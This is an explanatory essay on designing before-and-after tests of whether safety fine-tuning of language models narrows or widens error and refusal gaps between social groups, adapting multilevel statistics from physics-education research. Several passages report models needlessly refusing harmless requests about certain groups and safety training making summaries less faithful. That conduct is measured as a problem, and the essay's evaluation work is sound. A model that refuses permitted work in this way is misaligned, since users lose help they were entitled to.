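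Better evidence comes from changing a question without changing the physics. The 2013 review describes a version of the test with more everyday and stereotypically feminine contexts. Women did better on two of its questions, while men did worse on one and better on another. So wording affects scores on individual questions, but the overall gender gap stayed about the same. This suggests context explains little of the gap, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of unfairness.

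Morley and colleagues note that nine of the ten questions that worked differently for men and women in one study concern Newton's first two laws, the part of the test where guessing causes the most trouble. They leave open whether those questions are biased or reflect different levels of knowledge. Removing fair questions would hide part of the debt being measured, while keeping biased ones would exaggerate it.

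The same disagreement arises between countries. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (Naylor, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 at the University of Johannesburg. It found high DIF on 14 of the 30 questions after controlling for whether students had mastered each of three skills: applying vectors, understanding relationships between variables, and reading graphs. High DIF means a difference at least as large as that between 50% and 74% correct.

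Naylor and colleagues interpret this as a real difference in how the students reason about forces. That may be right, especially as the differences were concentrated in questions about force and contact. But three yes-or-no skills give only eight types of student, and students of the same type may still know different amounts of physics. Unfamiliar wording could also have produced some of the differences.

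### Hate speech classifiers and the items they face

A tester can give a language model sentences that differ only in the group they name. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports such a test, run in September 2026 on four language models used as hate speech classifiers. The test used HateCheck, a published set of 3,728 short labelled statements. It includes 421 sentence templates, each repeated with the same wording for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

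All four models looked accurate overall, scoring at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% of those about any other group.

Much of this difference came from the items. HateCheck has templates that exist only for some groups, and 81 of these test reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. Eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people were on such statements. To remove this effect, Wang and Song used only the shared templates and calculated

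excess error = error rate for one group − average error rate for the other six groups.

For Black people, the excess was 3.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). This gap is much smaller but has not clearly disappeared, and the estimate depends on only a few sentences.

A test of whether the model treats identical sentences differently should leave out the reclaimed slurs, but a test of how moderation affects Black users should include them, because people are harmed when their posts are removed for using such words about themselves. The mix of items can also distort a before-and-after comparison. If training made a model stricter about slurs, measured error rates would rise most for the groups whose items contain them, even if the model treated every group's slurs alike.

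The gap in missed hate speech, by contrast, remained when only the group's name changed. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed no clear difference.

The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 treated a statement of intense dislike for "women like you" as a personal matter, but called the same statement about trans people hate speech. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but they show that it gave different criteria for the same words.

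Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 points to 6.7 and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but chance could explain both changes. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 points to 6.7. Some of Hy4's explanations noted that immigrants were not on the list.

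HateCheck treats the same sentence about two groups as equally hateful. But the models may be responding to a real difference in how people use the words, since a hostile remark about "women like you" could be more likely to come from a personal quarrel than the same remark about trans people. This explanation is weak for some of the errors. DeepSeek and GLM flagged a threat to murder a trans person as hate speech, but not the same threat against "that woman".

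These errors matter beyond content moderation, because researchers often use language models to judge other models' outputs. Suppose a judge detects 85% of harmful outputs about women and 95% of those about other groups, and safety fine-tuning reduces the true rate of harmful outputs from 20% to 4% for everyone. The measured rate falls from 17% to 3.4% for women and from 19% to 3.8% for the others. The gap in women's favor appears to shrink from 2 points to 0.4, although the true rates were equal in both tests. Although the judge did not change between the tests, subtracting one gap from the other did not cancel out its errors.

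### When training changes how the test works

A before-and-after comparison also needs invariance over time. Morley and colleagues compared groups on each test separately, so their results don't show that the first and final tests measure the same thing. For students, the most likely problem is that guesses make up a larger share of correct answers before a course than after it.

The problem can be much worse for a base model, which has not learned to follow instructions. If a question asks for a single letter from A to D, the model may write another question instead of answering. An automatic marking program counts that as an error even if the model could have picked out the correct option. The score is therefore

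score = share of usable answers × accuracy on usable answers.

Alignment training usually raises the share of usable answers, whether or not it changes what the model knows. In these invented cases, training changes only the share of usable answers and leaves their accuracy the same.

| | Accuracy on usable answers | Usable before | Score before | Usable after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
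| Case 1, reference group | 70% | 60% | 42% | 98% | 69% |
| Case 1, other group | 70% | 40% | 28% | 98% | 69% |
| Case 2, reference group | 80% | 5% | 4% | 98% | 78% |
| Case 2, other group | 60% | 5% | 3% | 98% | 59% |

In case 1, a 14-point gap disappears because the model learned to use the answer format with both groups. In case 2, a 1-point gap grows to about 20 points because the base model's failure to use the format had hidden a difference in accuracy. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that training had removed an inequality in case 1 and created one in case 2.

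These changes matter to users because an answer in an unusable form is of little help. They are misleading only as evidence of what the model knows. Safety fine-tuning can also lower scores. If a model begins to refuse questions it used to answer correctly, its score falls even though its knowledge may be intact. If it refuses one group's questions more often, the gap in scores will widen.

Testers can reduce the format problem by showing the base model a few solved examples, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers instead of reading what it writes. They can also publish each group's share of usable answers and the accuracy on those answers. However, if a base model gives usable answers mainly to easy questions, that accuracy will be too high, and training that gets it to attempt hard questions too will look like a loss of ability.

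## Designing a before-and-after test of safety training

Once the test items and marking scheme work for both checkpoints, a tester can copy most of the remaining design from the education studies. The main difference is that a study of courses follows thousands of students, whereas a language model is a single learner, however many prompts the tester gives it.

### From students to models

| Study of courses | Test of safety training |
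|---|---|
| A course | A training run, from one saved checkpoint to a later one |
| The tests before and after | The same items, given to both checkpoints |
| A stratum of students | A stratum of requests, such as those written in one dialect or those about Black women |
| A test question | A test item: a prompt and a rule for marking the answer |
| The same course at another college | The same training with another random seed or another base model |
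| A lecture course, for comparison | The same training without the safety data |
| A student | No counterpart |

Students learn more or less separately, so a course can teach first-generation students badly without lowering anyone else's score. But a model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every request, so examples that teach it to refuse requests about one group will probably change how it answers requests about other groups. A tester therefore needs a second model for comparison. The common design of training a model on safety examples about ten groups and using ten other groups as an untreated comparison won't work, because the training may affect all twenty.

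Having one learner also limits what a large sample can show. The three-subject study had 18,791 students in 305 courses, but a tester who gives a model 18,791 prompts before and after safety fine-tuning has observed only one training run. The tester can measure the result of that run very precisely but can't tell whether a second run would turn out the same way. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Only repeated runs with different seeds can show how much the result depends on those choices.

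The number of training runs a test needs depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to know how one released assistant treats its users needs only that assistant and enough prompts, but a researcher who claims that a safety dataset widens gaps needs several training runs, because that claim covers models that nobody has trained yet.

Questioning the same model again can't show what a second training run would have produced. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers repeatedly gave six models a set of questions about social stereotypes and found that some answered more consistently than others. Those differences arise when a finished model generates its answers.

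Testers have an advantage over education researchers because they can often choose the sample size. The number of first-generation Black women who take physics is limited, but a tester can write more prompts for any stratum. Suppose strata deviate from their additive predictions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and error rates are near 20%. With 20 items, shrinkage gives a stratum's own error rate a weight of only 0.24, but with 400 items the weight is 0.86. Small strata remain a problem when the prompts have to come from real users or from speakers of a rare dialect.

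### Training with and without the safety data

To separate the effect of the safety data from that of the rest of alignment training, the tester needs a second model, trained from the same checkpoint on the same data without the safety examples. The contribution of the safety data is then

(gap after with safety data − gap before) − (gap after without safety data − gap before)

= gap after with safety data − gap after without safety data.

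Both runs start from the same checkpoint, so the baseline cancels when a tester subtracts one run's change score from the other's. The tester still needs the baseline to tell whether the gap narrowed or widened, but not to tell how much of the final gap is due to the safety data.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) used this design to compare two kinds of document instead of social groups. They wrote 940 pairs of documents from shared templates. One document in each pair contains a claim that fits accepted knowledge or norms, and the other contains a conflicting claim, such as health misinformation. The model summarises each document. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The gap is the share of faithful summaries for the accepted claims minus the share for the conflicting ones.

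The researchers started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and ran the public training pipeline of Tulu 3, an open model family, with and without its safety data. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Growth during preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safety data | 9.7 | 21.8 | 12.1 |
| Without safety data | 8.7 | 20.2 | 11.5 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

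During preference tuning, the gap grew by 12.1 points in the model with safety data and by 11.5 points in the model without them. Someone who tested only the first model might have blamed the safety data for the increase.

The differences in the bottom row are small because larger effects partly cancel out. For documents on safety-related subjects, removing the safety data made summaries more faithful by 2.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 7.5 points after preference tuning. For documents with false facts or wrong mathematics, it made them slightly less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training is a main cause of unfaithful summaries on safety-related subjects. The effect on mathematics, if it is real, is also an example of the problem of the single learner, because the safety data changed how the model handled documents on unrelated subjects.

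However, removing the safety data also lowered the average score on general abilities, from 67.4 to 59.5 after supervised fine-tuning and from 64.3 to 59.1 after preference tuning, so the two models differed in more than their safety behaviour. Replacing the safety examples with an equal number of ordinary ones would at least keep the amount of training the same. The overall difference of 1.6 points is also small enough that another pair of training runs might reverse it.

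A tester can also change the data instead of removing them. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary of a conflicting document became the better response, then repeated only the preference tuning. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. This is stronger evidence about a particular cause because the experiment changed which responses the training rewarded and left the earlier stages unchanged. For social groups, a tester could mark needless refusals of one group's requests as the worse response and see whether the gap in refusals shrinks.

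The tester has to keep everything except the training the same, including the prompt instructions, the judge and any guardrail. When Zahraei and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to reason before summarising, its gap rose from 26.1 points to 40.7 without further training.

### A statistical model of the errors

The regression is logistic, so it predicts the logarithm of the odds of an error (the log-odds). This version extends MAIHDA to two checkpoints and several training runs:

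log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁_j + … + β_p x_pj

+ t × (δ₀ + δ₁x₁_j + … + δ_p x_pj)

+ u_jt + v_it + t × (a_r + b_jr)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | 0 before training, 1 after |
| x_kj | 1 if stratum j has attribute k, 0 if it doesn't (all are 0 for the reference group) |
| β₀ | Additive prediction for the reference group before training |
| β_k | Difference that attribute k makes before training |
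| δ₀ | Predicted change for the reference group |
| δ_k | Extra change for strata with attribute k |
| u_jt | Deviation of stratum j from its additive prediction at checkpoint t |
| v_it | Difficulty of item i at checkpoint t |
| a_r | Shift that training run r causes in every stratum |
| b_jr | Extra shift that run r causes in stratum j alone |

The last four rows describe random effects, which the model assumes follow normal distributions centred on zero. Each stratum has two deviations, u_j0 and u_j1, and the model estimates the correlation between them from all the strata. Including this correlation limits the false changes that arise when a stratum has fewer items at one test than at the other. Each item's two difficulties are correlated in the same way, so the model benefits from the tester's reuse of items.

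The δ_k terms allow the effect of training to differ between groups. If δ for disability is positive, for instance, requests about disabled people benefited less from training than other requests, or suffered more. The stratum deviations measure how much better or worse each combination of attributes does than those attributes predict separately. All this depends on the bell-curve assumption, and *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, a simulation study, warns that the assumptions behind such shrinkage are likely to fail in practice.

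The effects of the training run are multiplied by t because every run starts from the same checkpoint, so they can't change the first score. For gaps, b_jr matters more than a_r. A run that makes the model slightly more error-prone with everyone has little effect on the gap, but a run that happens to make it worse with one stratum adds directly to that stratum's gap. With only one run, we can't separate b_jr from u_j1, so we can't tell an accident of that run from a lasting effect of the training.

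If several strata share a sentence template, the statistical model needs an effect for the template as well as for the individual prompt. Training runs without the safety data form a third condition, which needs its own δ terms and its own deviation for each stratum. Wrong answers, needless refusals and harmful outputs still need separate analyses.

### From log-odds to gaps

The coefficients don't directly show whether a gap in percentage points has narrowed. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of an error by 1 for every group, so every δ_k is zero. An error rate of 20% in the reference group falls to 8.4%, and a rate of 40% in another group falls to 19.7%. The gap narrows from 20 points to 11.3, even though the log-odds changed by the same amount in both groups.

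To get an interval for the change in the gap, the tester can fit the model by Bayesian methods, which produce several thousand sets of plausible values for all the symbols in the table. For each set, a program does the following:

1. It converts the log-odds for every item into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(log-odds)).
2. It averages these probabilities over the items in each stratum, which gives an error rate p_jt.
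3. It subtracts the reference group's rate, which gives the gap g_jt = p_jt − p_ref,t.
4. It subtracts the first gap from the second, which gives the change c_j = g_j1 − g_j0.

The middle 95% of the values of c_j form the interval.

The order of these steps matters. If the model errs 5% of the time on half the items in a stratum and 50% of the time on the other half, its error rate is 27.5%. But averaging the log-odds first and then converting the result to a probability would give 18.7%.

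The tester must also decide which training runs to include. For a claim about one released model, the program uses that run's own values of a_r and b_jr. For a claim about the training method, it averages over new runs drawn from the estimated bell curves, which makes the interval wider.

### A rule for the three verdicts

The education researchers' three verdicts also work for a model if the tester fixes a margin before the test. The margin is the largest change in the gap that would be too small to matter. If the interval for the change lies entirely below minus the margin, training narrowed the gap. If it lies entirely above plus the margin, training widened the gap. If it lies entirely between the two, training preserved the gap. Any other result leaves the question open. With a margin of 3 points:

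| 95% interval for the change in the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −9 to −4 | Narrowed |
| −2 to +1 | Preserved |
| +4 to +10 | Widened |
| −1 to +7 | Undecided, but training did not narrow the gap by more than 3 points |
| −8 to +8 | Undecided |

These signs apply to a group that starts with more errors than the reference group. A gap that changes sign, as the gap in needless refusals did in the multilingual experiment, needs its own label, such as "reversed". The tester should also publish each group's change, so that readers can spot any levelling down.

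Without a margin, testers tend to treat a result that is not statistically significant as evidence that nothing changed. The interval in the last row of the table, from −8 to +8, includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it is compatible with a large change in either direction. Smaller tests are more likely to produce intervals this wide, so a developer who would rather not find a problem could get a reassuring result by using a small sample.

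In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open assistants on harmless data, mainly conversations, to see whether ordinary customisation damages safety. Their methods train a small addition to the model and leave nearly all of its weights unchanged. After discarding some failed runs, they had 235 fine-tuned models in the main experiment and scored each one by its change from the original assistant. On a 100-point safety scale, the average change was −2.58 points, which was not significant. This result doesn't show that safety was preserved to within a margin of 2 points, because the best estimate is already outside that margin.

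The average also hid consistent patterns. One fine-tuning method, P-Tuning, lowered average safety in all eleven categories of harm, while another, IA³, raised it in six. Taraghi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can preserve, improve or damage safety, depending on the setting.

Some of the category results may partly reflect how the test works. Child abuse and adult content were among the safest categories at the start and had some of the steepest falls. Each category had only 30 prompts, and one of the four assistants started with a perfect score in five of the eleven categories, so its scores there could not rise.

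Choosing a margin means judging how much added harm is tolerable. If a group sends a million requests a month, a margin of 3 percentage points allows its disadvantage to grow by up to 30,000 errors a month without changing the verdict. The same margin would be too wide for harmful outputs that occur in 1% of answers, because the gap would count as preserved even if that rate doubled. A developer benefits from a wide margin, so it would be better if people from the affected groups helped to choose it.

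Rules for discarding failed models also need to be set before the test. Taraghi and colleagues trained 264 models and dropped 10 that produced invalid outputs and 19 whose conversational quality had collapsed. They acknowledge that excluding these models may understate the worst damage.

### How many test items?

If two groups each have an error rate of 20% before and after training, with 400 items per group in each test, the standard error of each rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The change in the gap combines four such rates, so its standard error is √(4 × 2²) = 4 points if the second test uses new items.

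Reusing the items reduces this. If r is the correlation between a model's errors on the same items before and after training, then

standard error of the change in the gap = 4 × √(1 − r) points.

With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is about 2.2 points. At this correlation, the model repeats 76% of its earlier errors and makes new ones on only 6% of the items it had gotten right.

The last two columns of this table give the number of items each cell needs for an 80% chance of the verdict "preserved" when the true gap hasn't changed. An 80% chance requires a standard error no larger than the margin divided by 3.24.

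| Correlation between the two tests | Standard error with 400 items per cell | Items per cell for a margin of 5 points | Items per cell for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (new items) | 4.0 points | 2,690 | 16,800 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 points | 1,880 | 11,800 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 points | 810 | 5,040 |

So 400 items per cell are too few to confirm that a gap stayed the same, unless the margin is wide. The correlation may also be low when the first checkpoint is a base model, because many of its errors come from failing to follow instructions. A small pilot would show which row applies.

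These figures assume independent items, but prompts made from the same template are not independent. Suppose a tester fills ten templates with forty names each for one group, and errors on prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. The 400 prompts then give about as precise an estimate of that group's error rate as 400 / (1 + 39 × 0.3) ≈ 31 independent prompts would. The estimate of the gap between two groups loses less precision if both use the same templates, because difficulty that a template adds for both groups cancels out. Adding templates is still better than adding names.

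When many strata share one reference group, a chance error in the reference group's rate affects every gap. If that group scores too well by chance on the second test, all the gaps seem to widen together, so it makes sense to give the reference group more items. With 19 other groups and a total of 8,000 items, the best division is about 1,490 for the reference group and 340 for each of the others. This reduces the standard error of each change in the gap from 2.2 points to about 1.9.

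### How many training runs?

Testing on more items can't make up for too few training runs. Zahraei and colleagues found their smallest gap, 3.8 points, in a published Tulu 3 checkpoint without safety training. The model summarised only the accepted claim faithfully in 70 of the document pairs, and only the conflicting one in 35. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which documents were chosen (p = 0.0009). But that calculation treats the model as fixed, so it doesn't show whether training another copy would produce a similar gap.

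Suppose the effect of safety fine-tuning on a gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. (The figure is invented, and a tester would have to estimate it.) The standard errors for the average effect of the training method are then:

- one run, 400 items per cell: √(2.2² + 3²) = 3.7 points;
- one run, 2,000 items per cell: √(2.2²/5 + 3²) = 3.2 points;
- five runs, the original 400 items per cell: √(2.2² + 3²/5) = 2.6 points, or less if part of the item error differs between runs.

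With only one run, the standard error can't fall below 3 points however many items the tester adds.

With only a few runs, the estimate of how much runs vary is also poor, so the interval has to be wider. If the observed standard deviation is 3 points and the test items add no error, the 95% interval is ±27 points with two runs, ±7.5 with three, ±3.7 with five and ±2.1 with ten. The multilevel model can give narrower intervals because it estimates the variation in b_jr from all the strata together. Even so, five runs seem like a sensible minimum for a claim about a training method with a margin of 5 points.

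Taraghi and colleagues ran each setting three times and averaged the results. They note that averaging can hide occasional unstable runs and that more seeds would make their conclusions firmer.

Repeating the training of a large model is expensive, and small models are an imperfect substitute. Zahraei and colleagues measured a gap of 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. A cheaper option is to save a checkpoint just before adding the safety data and repeat only the training after that point. If the safety data are added during supervised fine-tuning, this avoids repeating pretraining.

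Changing the seed also doesn't show whether a result applies to other base models. In Taraghi and colleagues' experiment, the assistant based on Gemma became less safe on average in all eleven categories, while the one based on Llama 3 hardly changed. Testing only one of them would have led to a misleading general conclusion.

### Existing tools

No published study appears to have applied MAIHDA to an AI system's scores before and after training. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes multilevel models, which include MAIHDA, as "largely absent from AI evaluation practice" and reports that methods ignoring the grouping of test items can find differences between AI models that aren't there. But existing tools cover most of what a tester would need.

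In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) estimate a system's performance for many small groups at a single point in time. They tested the method on a system that picks out diabetes patients for extra care. A sample of 5,000 patients included only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Four categories of race, four of age and two of gender make 32 groups. The regression has a term for each group and each single attribute. A penalty on the size of the terms sets many of them to zero, so the estimates for small groups also use data from groups that share their attributes. These estimates were much closer to the truth than averages calculated separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as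 they should.

The method needs only an estimate for each group and the variance of that estimate, so a tester could give it changes in error rates rather than the rates themselves. However, it assumes that chance errors in different groups are independent, which is wrong if the groups share templates or a training run. Herlihy and colleagues also show how to test whether interactions between attributes improve the fit. They detected no differences between groups in the rate at which the system missed patients who needed care, but concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the groups fared equally well.

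*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) uses the method most similar to MAIHDA in AI fairness research, a logistic regression in which each group's log-odds vary around an additive prediction. In the paper's census data, the smaller gender group had 9,216 people, but the smallest combination of gender, nationality and race had 5. When fitted to a tenth of the training data, the model predicted incomes in new data better than separate group rates did, but no better than an ordinary logistic regression.

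Foulds and colleagues also calculate the uncertainty in how much unfairness changes between the original data and a classifier's decisions. A tester could use the same method to compare the checkpoints before and after training. But the method fits a separate statistical model to each side of the comparison, so it ignores the correlation between two tests that share items and would make the change look more uncertain than it is.

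The software package evalstats calculates confidence intervals for small samples without Bayesian methods. Its documentation in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not yet recommend a method for comparing unpaired samples, which a tester needs when two groups have different items.

The most adaptable tool is HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use it to compare models across subjects and amounts of reasoning. Their examples don't include social groups or stages of training, but a user can write a new regression with terms for both.

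In one of their examples, four models made ten attempts at each of 165 practical tasks. On most tasks, the models passed either all ten attempts or none. Ten attempts at one task therefore give little more information than one, and a regression that treats them as ten independent items will greatly understate the uncertainty. Letting each task have its own success rate solves the problem, as the item effects v_it do in the model for safety training.

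To decide whether two results are equivalent, a tester should compare an interval for the difference between them with a margin, instead of using HiBayES's rule. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely within the wider one. Suppose a model makes 4 errors on 20 items for one group and 120 errors on 400 items for another. The observed error rates are 20% and 30%, with 95% intervals of about 8–42% and 26–35%. Under the rule, the groups would count as equivalent, although the true difference could be more than 25 points.

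The starting assumptions in the examples would also need changing. Several assume that the standard deviation among related groups is almost certainly below 0.2 in log-odds, or about 3 points when the error rate is 20%. Thousands of items per benchmark easily outweigh this assumption, but 20 items per stratum would not. A tester who kept it with so few items would tend to find small changes even where training had produced large ones.

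## Groups that are not fixed and are hard to label

The regression for safety training assumes each request's stratum is known. In the physics courses, students reported their own race and gender. A language model receives only text, and testers use "group" to mean at least four different things related to that text.

### One request, four groups

Suppose a Black woman types this in standard American English: "Write a speech about deaf people's rights in the voice of an elderly Scottish farmer." A tester could sort the request by

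- the person using the system, a Black woman;
- the people the text is about, who are deaf;
- the way the text is written, in standard American English;
- the persona named in the prompt, an elderly Scottish farmer.

If the model refuses, the Black woman loses out. If it writes an insulting speech, deaf people do.

Researchers have made parts of this division before. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) separates the genders of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues distinguish fairness to the user from fairness to the people a system ranks or judges. They point out that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

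A gap for one kind of group says little about the others. Suppose a model refuses 12% of harmless requests about deaf people and 2% of all other harmless requests, a gap of 10 points. If 10% of deaf users' requests and 1% of hearing users' requests are about deaf people, the refusal rates for the users are

deaf users: 0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.0%;

hearing users: 0.01 × 12% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.1%.

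The gap between users is only 0.9 points. It could reverse if hearing users asked more often about another subject the model tends to refuse.

The same caution applies to published results. Al Hasan and Biswas sorted prompts by the people they mention, Neuwinger and colleagues by language, and Tan and colleagues by the persona the model had to adopt. A high refusal rate for prompts about Jewish people, for example, doesn't show how often the model refuses requests from Jewish users.

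### Different signals for the same user

People testing how a model treats its users often signal the user's group with a single cue, such as a typical first name. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of cue matters. They expanded 501 questions about health, salaries and legal rights, whose correct answers don't depend on race or gender, into 14.8 million prompts. They signalled race with a first name, earlier conversations, a direct statement such as "User is a Black male", or African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Many but not all Black Americans speak it, and so do some people who are not Black.

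In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three subjects, at least two cues clearly gave opposite results on whether Black or White users got more favourable answers. A tester who used only one cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from most cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

Dialect agreed least with the other cues, and it can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't link it to race. When the researchers asked OLMo 2 to guess users' race, it never answered "Black" based on African American English. Yet its answers differed more between that dialect and standard English than the other two models' answers did.

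*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's group in seven models. It tested for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, for 24 combinations. A name in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) produced a significant difference in 1 of the 24, while a direct statement of the group in the user's own message produced one in 20. Conversations by real people, the most natural cue, produced differences in 9, and another cue led to exactly the same conclusions in only two of those. The researchers used just five conversations per group and did not control the topics, so some of these differences may come from the topics.

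Safety fine-tuning could change how a model responds to direct statements of identity without changing how it responds to dialect. Testers should therefore report the change in the gap separately for each cue, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend for gaps at a single point in time.

### When the users change

Researchers can follow students through a course, though not perfectly. Only 49% of the 16,810 students in Le and colleagues' data took both tests, but the researchers knew which students had missed a test and could estimate the missing scores.

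Chatbot users are often anonymous. They come and go, and they adapt to the model. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the request, try another product or stop asking about that subject. In this invented example, one group of users sends 1,000 harmless requests a week before safety fine-tuning and 900 afterwards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 800, of which 5% refused | 800, of which 5% refused |
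| Requests on a sensitive subject | 200, of which 40% refused | 100, of which 50% refused |
| All requests | 12% refused | 10% refused |

The model became stricter, but the refusal rate fell because people sent half as many sensitive requests. If the reference group's rate stayed at 6%, the gap would seem to narrow from 6 points to 4.

A fixed set of prompts makes the two tests comparable again. If the tester gives both checkpoints the original 1,000 requests, the refusal rate rises from 12% to 14%, which correctly shows that the model became stricter.

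But this measures only prompts, so it misses the users who gave up and the effort of those who found a wording that worked. It also can't cover a whole conversation, because a user's second message depends on the model's first reply. Eloundou and colleagues therefore replayed only the first message of each stored chat. A developer who can see live traffic should also track how many requests people send on each subject, since a sudden drop may mean that people have stopped trying.

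### Categories as tools

Education researchers such as Van Dusen and colleagues also describe racial and gender categories as socially constructed and fluid. They use the categories to study what happens to the people society assigns to them. In their 2025 guide, they kept students in the groups the students had chosen.

A language model may itself assign some of the group labels. Tonneau and colleagues compared the race that a cue signalled with the race that the model guessed from the prompt. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by about $1,240 between guessed races and by about $240 between signalled races, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. A model's guess when asked is only indirect evidence of what influences its other answers. Still, testers may need both the user's own identity, to show who is harmed, and the model's guess, which may help explain the harm.

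### What label errors do to a gap

Even when testers agree on what a group means, they will put some prompts in the wrong one. Suppose that 90% of the prompts labelled A really belong to group A and 80% of those labelled B belong to group B. If the true error rates are 10% for A and 30% for B, the tester will observe

labelled A: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%;

labelled B: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%.

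The true gap is 20 points, but the observed gap is 14. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, derive the general rule:

observed gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap.

Here α is the share of prompts labelled A that belong to B, and β is the share of prompts labelled B that belong to A. In the example, the factor is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

If the factor is the same at both tests, the change in the gap shrinks but keeps its sign. If the tester relabels the prompts with different accuracy for the second test, almost anything can happen:

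| Labels at the second test | Factor before and after | True gap (points) | Observed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.7, 0.7 | 20 → 12 | 14 → 8.4 |
| Less accurate | 0.7, 0.5 | 20 → 20 | 14 → 10 |
| Perfect | 0.7, 1.0 | 20 → 14 | 14 → 14 |

The gap in the second row appears to narrow only because the labels are less accurate, while perfect labels hide a real narrowing in the third row. Evaluating both checkpoints on the same prompts with the same labels prevents both mistakes.

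A constant factor can still change the conclusion. If the factor is 0.7 and the margin is 3 points, a true widening of 4 points would appear as 2.8, and a tester with a large enough sample would conclude that training preserved the gap. A tester who knows the factor can divide the observed change by it, but this also increases the standard error, for example from 2 points to 2.9.

Labeling errors distort the measured gap most when a group is small. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of the people in each of two groups, A and B, and B makes up 5% of users. Among every 10,000 users, it correctly labels 475 members of B but also labels 475 members of A as B. Half of the B labels are therefore wrong, and the observed gap is only about half the true one. If B made up 10% of users, the observed gap would be about 67% of the true one. So if B's share fell from 10% to 5% between two tests,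 a constant true gap of 20 points would appear to narrow from 13.5 points to 9.9, even though neither the model nor the classifier had changed.

Labelling errors shrink interactions between attributes even more than they shrink gaps on a single attribute. An interaction between two attributes is a difference between two gaps. If labelling errors reduce the observed gap for each attribute to 0.7 of its true size, and the errors are independent, the observed interaction is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its true size. Noisy labels can therefore make disadvantages look additive when they are not.

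### When the errors are not random

The formula assumes that label errors don't depend on the outcome, so the B prompts that a tester mistakes for A must have the same error rate as other B prompts. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how inaccurate the observed gap can be when this assumption fails.

They imagine a lender that approves every applicant from a rich neighbourhood and none from a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants of race a and 30 of race b, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for race a and 30% for race b, a gap of 40 points. Without knowing anyone's race, an auditor labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood a and everyone in the poor one b. Since 30% of the labels in each neighbourhood are wrong, the formula predicts an observed gap of 0.4 × 40 = 16 points. But the auditor finds a gap of 100 points,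 because every b applicant with the wrong label got a loan and every a applicant with the wrong label didn't.

Dialect labels could cause the same problem. Suppose a classifier recognises African American English by its most distinctive features, and those features also trigger a model's errors. The classifier will then label requests with few of those features as standard English, and the gap will look larger than it is. If safety fine-tuning stopped the model from reacting to those features, the measured gap would also shrink by more than the true gap.

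One remedy is to use probabilities instead of firm labels. Each applicant from the rich neighbourhood counts as 70% of an a and 30% of a b, and each applicant from the poor one counts as 30% of an a and 70% of a b. The estimated approval rates are then 70% and 30%, which match the true rates.

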